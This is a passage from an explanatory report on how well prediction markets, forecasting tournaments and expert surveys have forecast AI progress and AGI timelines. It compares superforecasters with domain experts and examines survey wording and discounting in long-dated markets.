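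The study usually cited for the claim came later. In it, IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and his colleagues found that the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the intelligence market on 139 questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than 20 percent of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and they do not know which data he saw.

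They also acknowledge that the study did not compare superforecasters with analysts. The outside forecasts came from a prediction poll of both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. The project used its weighting and extremizing formula to combine their answers, whereas the analysts' forecasts came from a market price. The project had no market made up only of superforecasters that year.

The difference in method may explain much of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the evidence and found that the project's prediction market, where outsiders traded, did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse. Nobody knows how accurate the analysts would have been if the project had applied its best formula to their forecasts. The project's researchers picked that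 formula after seeing the results, which usually exaggerates a method's advantage, although several of their other formulas came within 2 percent of it.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an account from the project that fits this explanation. The project beat the intelligence market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market.

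Other differences could have helped the outsiders. They received gift cards for their work, and the analysts may have traded in spare moments on countries they did not cover. A classified market also has few potential traders. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that instead of building another market, the agencies build a platform that combines stated probabilities.

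The similar performance of the two markets is still surprising, because only the analysts could see classified information. On these questions, it either added little or did not make up for the disadvantages of the analysts' market. Experiments have also found that people give secret information more weight than public information, so access to it could make some forecasts worse. Secret information may still matter for AI questions. An employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased model has much better evidence about next month's release than any outsider, whereas an intercepted phone call may be weak evidence of whether a government will fall by June.

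### SciCast and technical milestones

IARPA also funded SciCast, a market on science and technology that is the closest earlier test of markets on technical milestones. In 2013 it replaced DAGGRE, which had covered foreign events. Hanson's slides from that year, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013), report that DAGGRE had about 100 open questions and 300 users a month. The team planned ten times as many of each for SciCast. DAGGRE had paid its users, while SciCast offered points and a place on a leaderboard, according to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014). Partnerships with scientific societies helped SciCast find specialists.

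SciCast also let traders make conditional bets. A trader might bet that a laboratory would build a certain type of quantum computer by 2016 if a particular component was available by 2015. If the component was not available in time, SciCast would cancel the bet. Under the logarithmic rule, such a bet changes the estimated chance of the computer given the component, but not the estimated chance that the component will be available. An expert on computers can therefore improve one part of the forecast without changing the part that an expert on components understands better. A market on AI could similarly link the supply of chips, the score of the next large model and the date of some commercial use.

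An IARPA poster reports more than 10,000 participating scientists and engineers, over 700 questions, and accuracy that exceeded benchmarks by "up to 40%". This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because "up to" describes the best result rather than the typical one, the claim comes from the agency that paid for the project, and the poster does not include how hard the benchmarks were to beat. The project shows that specialists will forecast technical milestones for points. But it could score only questions that resolved while it was running, so it provides no record of forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

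### Metaculus and the date of AGI

The most widely cited crowd forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, which is a prediction poll, although many people call it a prediction market. Its two best-known AGI questions ask when someone will announce a system that meets these conditions:

| Kind of task | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
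| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, about what pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions called MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS at the first attempt |
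| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In both cases a single system has to do everything on the list, so a chess program joined to a chatbot would not qualify.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on criteria like these went from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900. October 2032 was then a little over six years away, so the rapid shortening of forecasts in earlier years had at least paused.

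The criteria make these dates hard to use. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a particular problem because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, which includes old exam papers. A system could be far better than most students at mathematics and still fail this condition because its training data contained too many exams. The requirement to build a model car could also delay the "general" date until years after AI had transformed office work. And a system that met all four conditions might still be unable to run a small business for a month.

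Neither question therefore matches the definition of AGI based on economically valuable work. To forecast that kind of AGI, someone would have to estimate how long before or after the Metaculus date it will arrive. The change in the median also reflects both new evidence about AI and changes in who answers and how they interpret the rules.

### Markets that use real money

Kalshi and Polymarket, two large betting platforms, have listed contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month, and on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a given date. The ranking contracts resolve quickly, so they can build up a track record. The announcement contracts are easy to settle, but they measure what a company chooses to say, and OpenAI might have commercial reasons to announce AGI early or to avoid the term.

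Researchers have not settled whether real money makes markets more accurate. According to technicalities and colleagues, one study of American football found no significant difference in accuracy between real-money and play-money markets, and another study found that real-money markets did better on events outside sport. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyses 1,141 resolved markets on Hypermind, a smaller platform. Prices differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, but this is the company's account of its own product. The data run from May 2014 to July 2026, so only contracts opened in roughly the first two years could have lasted ten years.

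### Why a ten-year price is hard to read

Prices in real-money markets can understate the probability of distant events, because traders could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and a safe bond pays 4 percent a year. An investor who puts 1/1.04^10, or about 68 cents, into the bond today will have $1 in ten years. Even someone certain that AGI will arrive by then should therefore pay no more than about 68 cents for the contract.

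Dividing the price by 0.68 does not give the probability, because people who bet on "no" have to wait for their money too. Let d be today's value of a dollar paid when the market resolves, and let p be a trader's probability that the event will happen. Ignoring fees, the trader will buy "yes" only if it costs less than d × p. A "no" share costs $1 minus the price of "yes", so the trader will buy "no" only if the price of "yes" is above 1 − d(1 − p). Between these two prices, the trader does better by buying the bond.

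The table shows the two limits for someone who gives the event a 10 percent chance:

| Years to payout | Most that a certain winner is worth today | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 5 | 82 cents | 8.2 cents | 26 cents |
| 10 | 68 cents | 6.8 cents | 39 cents |
| 20 | 46 cents | 4.6 cents | 59 cents |

If the ten-year contract trades at 35 cents, a newcomer who thinks the true probability is 10 percent has no reason to bet against it, so the price could stay far too high even though well-informed people know it is wrong. For a one-year contract, the range of prices at which such a person stays out is less than 4 cents wide.

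Markets that use points avoid this problem, since nobody can invest the points in a bond, but users may still prefer questions that reward them sooner. Unlike an election, AGI could also change how much the winnings are worth. If AI makes everyone much richer, or causes a catastrophe, a dollar won may be worth much less to the winner, which gives people who expect dramatic change another reason not to bet on it.

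The platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes, as Kalshi has done on open positions. With 4 percent interest, each dollar staked grows to $1.48 over ten years. If the winner receives the full $1.48, a certain win is worth a full dollar today, and the range in which nobody wants to trade disappears.

This works only for traders whose alternative is a safe bond. Someone who expects AGI soon may also expect shares in AI companies to return 10 percent a year. For that person, a certain win paid in ten years with 4 percent annual interest is worth only about 57 cents on the dollar today, because (1.04/1.10)^10 is 0.57. The people with the strongest views on early AGI would keep their money in shares. All traders also have to trust that the platform will still exist and pay its debts in ten years.

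Another remedy is to trade short-dated milestones. A market could offer a contract on whether an AI system will complete a specified month-long software project by the end of 2027, instead of one on AGI by 2036. The interest problem almost disappears, and the outcome shows whether the traders were right. But someone still has to judge how much closer the milestone would bring AGI. A contract on AGI by 2036, conditional on the milestone being met, could supply that judgment, but it would have to stay open until 2036.

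A market could also resolve early by paying according to the Metaculus median a year from now. Traders would get their money quickly, but they would be forecasting what other forecasters will believe. If a popular mistake is likely to last another year, traders can profit by betting in line with it.

### Thin trading and people who know the answer

If a long-dated question attracts few traders, its price may reflect one person's opinion or stay unchanged for weeks. An automated market maker guarantees that anyone can trade, but a small subsidy makes the price easy to move. In the example with b = 100, one person could move the forecast by 12 percentage points by spending 28 points. Correcting such a move requires other traders who notice it and have enough incentive to reverse it.

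Asking for a date instead of a yes or no makes the subsidy more expensive. If a sponsor wants separate probabilities for 20 possible years of arrival and starts with all of them equal, the maximum loss is b × ln 20, or about 300 with b = 100, compared with 69 for a single yes-or-no question. That is still small compared with intelligence budgets, but it covers only the market maker's losses and is not enough to get people with relevant knowledge to spend an afternoon on the question.

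People inside AI companies have the most relevant knowledge, at least about products and tests, so their trades can make prices more accurate. Using inside knowledge was the whole purpose of the intelligence market, where every trader had access to secrets. On a public market, employees who trade on secrets may be breaking their employer's rules and taking money from people who could not have known the answer. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

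Insiders can also make a market less accurate in the long run. If outsiders expect to lose to employees, they will stop trading, and the price will contain less information whenever no employee is active. Some employees could also change the outcome. A manager who has bet against a June release has a personal reason to delay it until July, and may be able to do so.

Inside knowledge is most useful for contracts with short deadlines. An employee may know that a model will come out on Thursday or that it has already passed a test, but not when AGI will arrive. Short-term milestone contracts therefore solve much of the interest problem but make inside information more valuable. A sponsor can limit the harm by choosing milestones that an independent body will test after trading closes, using problems the companies have not seen. Employees would still know more than outsiders about how good their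 models are, but they would not know the result.

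## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

A tournament avoids some of the problems of long-dated markets, because its organisers can pay participants and ask everyone the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held one on AI and other threats to humanity. That tournament is the most direct test of whether the intelligence tournament's format works for AI. Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project was among the researchers, and nearly half of the participants were superforecasters.

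### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for subject experts and skilled forecasters to talk to each other, compete for money, and converge on good predictions.

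Paying for accuracy doesn't work when the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned three months earlier that feedback on such forecasts is slow and good proxies are hard to find. The organisers therefore paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. If someone predicts that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction will be 2 percent and it turns out to be 0.4 percent, that prediction can be judged poor without waiting until 2100. The institute calls skill at predicting others' forecasts intersubjective accuracy and wants to learn whether it is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

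The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts were more worried about catastrophe than superforecasters were, and that the gap, in percentage points, was widest on AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
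| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Such small percentages may depend heavily on how the question is asked. The researchers also surveyed members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

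Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that an outcome would soon embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be.

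The first of these observations also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower risks on average, but this is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. A worried person who wrongly assumes that others are worried too will predict their forecasts badly, even if the worry is justified.

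Some participants blamed the format. One wrote below the announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics. According to another reader, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The 3 percent figure may therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher would have given. The institute has since tried smaller collaborations between people who disagree.

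### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
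| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the four results together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all four results. In the extreme case, the gold-level result would never occur without the other three. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the gold-level result alone, which the experts rated less than four times as likely as the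 superforecasters did.

Across all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

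The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, but it is also possible that specialists expect a lot from whatever technology they work on, and that AI happened to advance quickly.

Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This result alone doesn't justify the same conclusion about AI. The best score on MATH rose from 50 percent in mid-2022 to 70 percent a year later, so a forecast of no change would have been 20 percentage points too low.

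The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. On the AI questions, however, both groups erred in the same direction, so the median retained most of their error.

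### Track records and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the danger than participants overall.

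Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck in the scores lowers the observed correlation, which equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation that reflects skill. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation a study can distinguish from zero, so the finding doesn't rule out a modest link.

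However, more questions of the same kind might not help. According to a passage from the tournament's report quoted by one commenter, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps expect the same test scores in 2024, the scores are not evidence for either camp's view of 2100. The camps disagree about what happens after AI becomes very capable, such as whether people can keep control of it, and a forecaster could predict test scores very well without knowing anything about that.

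This weakens the case for using track records to choose experts on extinction from AI. A good record on short-term questions is a reason to take someone's next short-term forecast seriously, but so far it is little reason to trust their forecast of extinction.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligent machines, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. The result will hardly separate the two groups unless he does, in which case the experts will have been much closer, though 9 percent would still be a poor forecast. Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the US economy, so the institute can also check whether people who were right about test scores were right about these social and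 economic outcomes.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

There was an earlier sign that forecasters expected too little of AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, in June of each of the next four years. They predicted a best score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark in June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3 percent.

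That famous miss depended on the question's closing date. The best score had been about 7 percent until that day, when Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical texts, was published with a score of 50 percent. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasters were still wrong to give such a narrow range, since 50 percent lay far out in its tail. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering.

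Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports better forecasting results for the following year, when he made his own forecasts. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. The MATH score was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU score somewhat above, and both were well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again assigned almost no probability to the actual MMLU score, though a participant pointed out that the platform's interface had earlier limited how wide a range people could enter.

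Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from the persuasion tournament, using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the still-unknown outcomes. He ranked the tournament's AI experts below Metaculus and himself, and its superforecasters below the experts. This ranking is weak evidence because it rests on only two questions and Steinhardt placed himself near the top. But the later results for MATH and MMLU also showed that the tournament's experts had been more accurate than its superforecasters.

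The superforecasters' first-stage forecasts suggest that they had missed some news. They gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, though Minerva reached 50 percent at about the time those forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts by the final stage, and Steinhardt allows that some may have run out of time.

He had published his reasoning in advance, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected larger models and better ways of getting them to reason in steps to raise the MATH score, and he thinks both did. But he had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data, and that a new model might have less mathematical training than the old one. With only two questions, checking the reasoning is a useful addition to a numerical score, because a forecaster with the wrong explanation may not be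 right next time.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for a general audience, asked for forecasts of the end of 2025 in a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. (Epoch AI collects data on AI progress.)

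| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
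| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The large underestimates on benchmarks had mostly disappeared. Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it had raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

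Respondents' ranges were also reasonable. They could give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, and Epoch AI found that 70 to 87 percent of the ranges did, depending on the benchmark. For revenue, only 58 percent of the ranges contained the actual figure.

Some of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the companies' combined revenue was closer to $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the better starting value, so the old figure explains roughly 40 percent of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, almost fivefold in a year.

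The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, before the question about it could be settled, which is a risk when a question depends on a company's own risk categories.

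These respondents were very different from the participants in the persuasion tournament. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts may have been better because forecasters learned from 2022, or only because this survey attracted people who already expected fast progress.

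Even within this group, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because forecasters such as Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades, disagree mainly about what high test scores mean for the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the respondents' 2030 date is on track too. That inference is weak, since people with later dates were about as accurate.

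### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 forecasts that people entered in AI Digest's second survey in January can't be fully scored until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and far too low for revenue. When she checked her 2026 forecasts early, those on software already looked too low.

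Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest task horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. A task horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes about half the time. The longest was about five hours when she made the forecast, and her median prediction was 24 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

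METR's measurement could not confirm this by itself, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models. Better evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. A forecast about the final number may still be impossible to score if models improve beyond what the test can measure.

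Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20 percent chance. She reviewed them on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with help from two AI models. AI systems had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad. They could probably make a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, they were still far from being able to organise a wedding. They had produced mathematics that seemed good enough for a leading journal, but perhaps could not yet write the paper unaided.

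She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't establish that. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. The actual number by then was between two and four, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while she judged logistics and video to be roughly on schedule.

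Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks by less since 2022, but they still underestimate it, most clearly in mathematics. They also underestimated 2025 revenue by a wide margin. Cotra's record shows the risk of correcting for past errors mechanically. If she had responded to her 2025 results by lowering all her capability forecasts, she would have done worse on software and mathematics in 2026.

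### Why forecasters underestimated AI

Some of the apparent bias may come from having too few independent questions. The persuasion tournament's evidence on AI comes from four related results, and two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, also produced Steinhardt's most striking findings. A few advances in language models could account for most of the errors. But different forecasters underestimated Cybench scores and AI companies' revenue years later, so bad luck on a couple of tests does not fully explain the bias.

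Forecasters may also have used the wrong reference class. Expecting little change worked well for participants on many of the 38 questions but badly on AI benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7 to 49 percent within a year, and the best score on MATH later rose similarly. Epoch AI found that some people who underestimated Cybench had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. But extending the trend would not have predicted Minerva's score on MATH. Given the history of earlier benchmarks, forecasters have reason to give wide ranges as well as higher medians.

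Superforecasters' weak technical knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between them and the experts, and the first-stage forecasts for MATH support it. It explains less about the error both groups shared, since the experts also gave the four AI results an average probability of only about one in four. The gap also does not seem to be permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

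The reference class best explains the pattern because it accounts for both the errors on AI and the respectable results elsewhere. But nobody has tested this explanation against the alternatives with the kind of random assignment IARPA's tournament used. Organisers could randomly assign superforecasters to receive the score histories of past benchmarks, a briefing from AI researchers, or neither. All three groups would then forecast scores on several dozen new tests, chosen to cover skills that do not all improve together.

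## Expert surveys and repeated panels on AI and its effects

Surveys can reach many more of the people who build AI than forecasting tournaments, which mostly attract people who enjoy forecasting. But survey respondents usually answer only once and are not rewarded for accuracy. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

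### What AI researchers expect

The main question is when the world will have high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions have stayed the same, which makes the surveys easier to compare.

The samples have changed more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) answered. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second survey used the same two conferences. The third had 2,778 participants. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the fourth, which ran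 in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50 percent. The occupations column comes from a different question, about when machines could do every job.

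| Survey | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

AI Impacts calculates these dates by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each future year and finding the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, so they are not the median researcher's answer. If a third of respondents think such machines will never exist, the others must average 75 percent before the combined forecast reaches 50 percent. A skeptical minority can therefore make the date decades later.

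Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved. The expected wait then fell from 38 years in the summer of 2022 to 24 in October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, and to 18 by the end of 2024. Repeated shifts in one direction suggest that respondents were slow to take in the evidence, because if they could have predicted that they would soon choose an earlier date, they should have chosen it already. But three shifts are too few to establish this, and some of the change since 2022 may come from drawing respondents from more venues.

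Low response rates are a more familiar worry. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 percent had responded in 2023, and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Most of the groups that AI Impacts could compare responded at similar rates, but within the same job or country, people who responded could still hold different opinions from those who didn't.

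In the latest survey, 51 percent of respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. Because only 10 percent of those invited responded, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to about 95 percent, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, but inviting more people would not by itself narrow the range.

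The survey also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on, and this may make its forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to correct a survey of thousands, but they show that the choice of whom to invite can affect the result. The difference could arise because company researchers know more about AI or because they have more reason to be optimistic about it.

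### Why the wording matters so much

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. This makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

Sarma and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents not to consider that. The question, as given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excludes work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

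The questions just before the one about full automation may have made full automation seem harder. The 774 people who answered it had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may set a higher standard than someone who has read "every task". Averaging probabilities may also widen the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, if more people doubt that machines could ever do the hardest jobs. The two forecasts were much closer at the early end, reaching a 10 percent probability in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

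Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. They could learn part of the reason by leaving out the preliminary questions for a random half of respondents. Wording matters even when the definition stays the same, and Sarma and colleagues say it can move forecast dates by 10 to 15 years.

Questions about danger have a similar problem. When the 2024 survey asked for the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power, the mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median 10 percent. Portfolio contrasts this with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos.

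An official should therefore not treat 2042 as a measurement when planning, because another question in the same survey gives 2098. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stays almost constant. Since 2022, the date for tasks has moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier, so researchers seem to expect faster progress than they did then.

### A panel that returns to the same people

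The results of a survey that recruits new people each time can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half the respondents expect AGI in 2040 and half in 2060, for an average of 2050. If three quarters of the next sample expect 2040 and the rest expect 2060, the average falls to 2045. Surveying the same people each time avoids this, as long as the forecasts of those who drop out don't differ from those of the people who stay.

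The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists the experts as leading computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a $1,071,000 grant for the panel from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI.

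*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Philip Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan, describes the project. Most of the panel's published forecasts cover such things as test scores, work hours and electricity use, which are closer to the milestones Narayanan accepts than to the extinction probabilities he criticises.

The panel has also forecast AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

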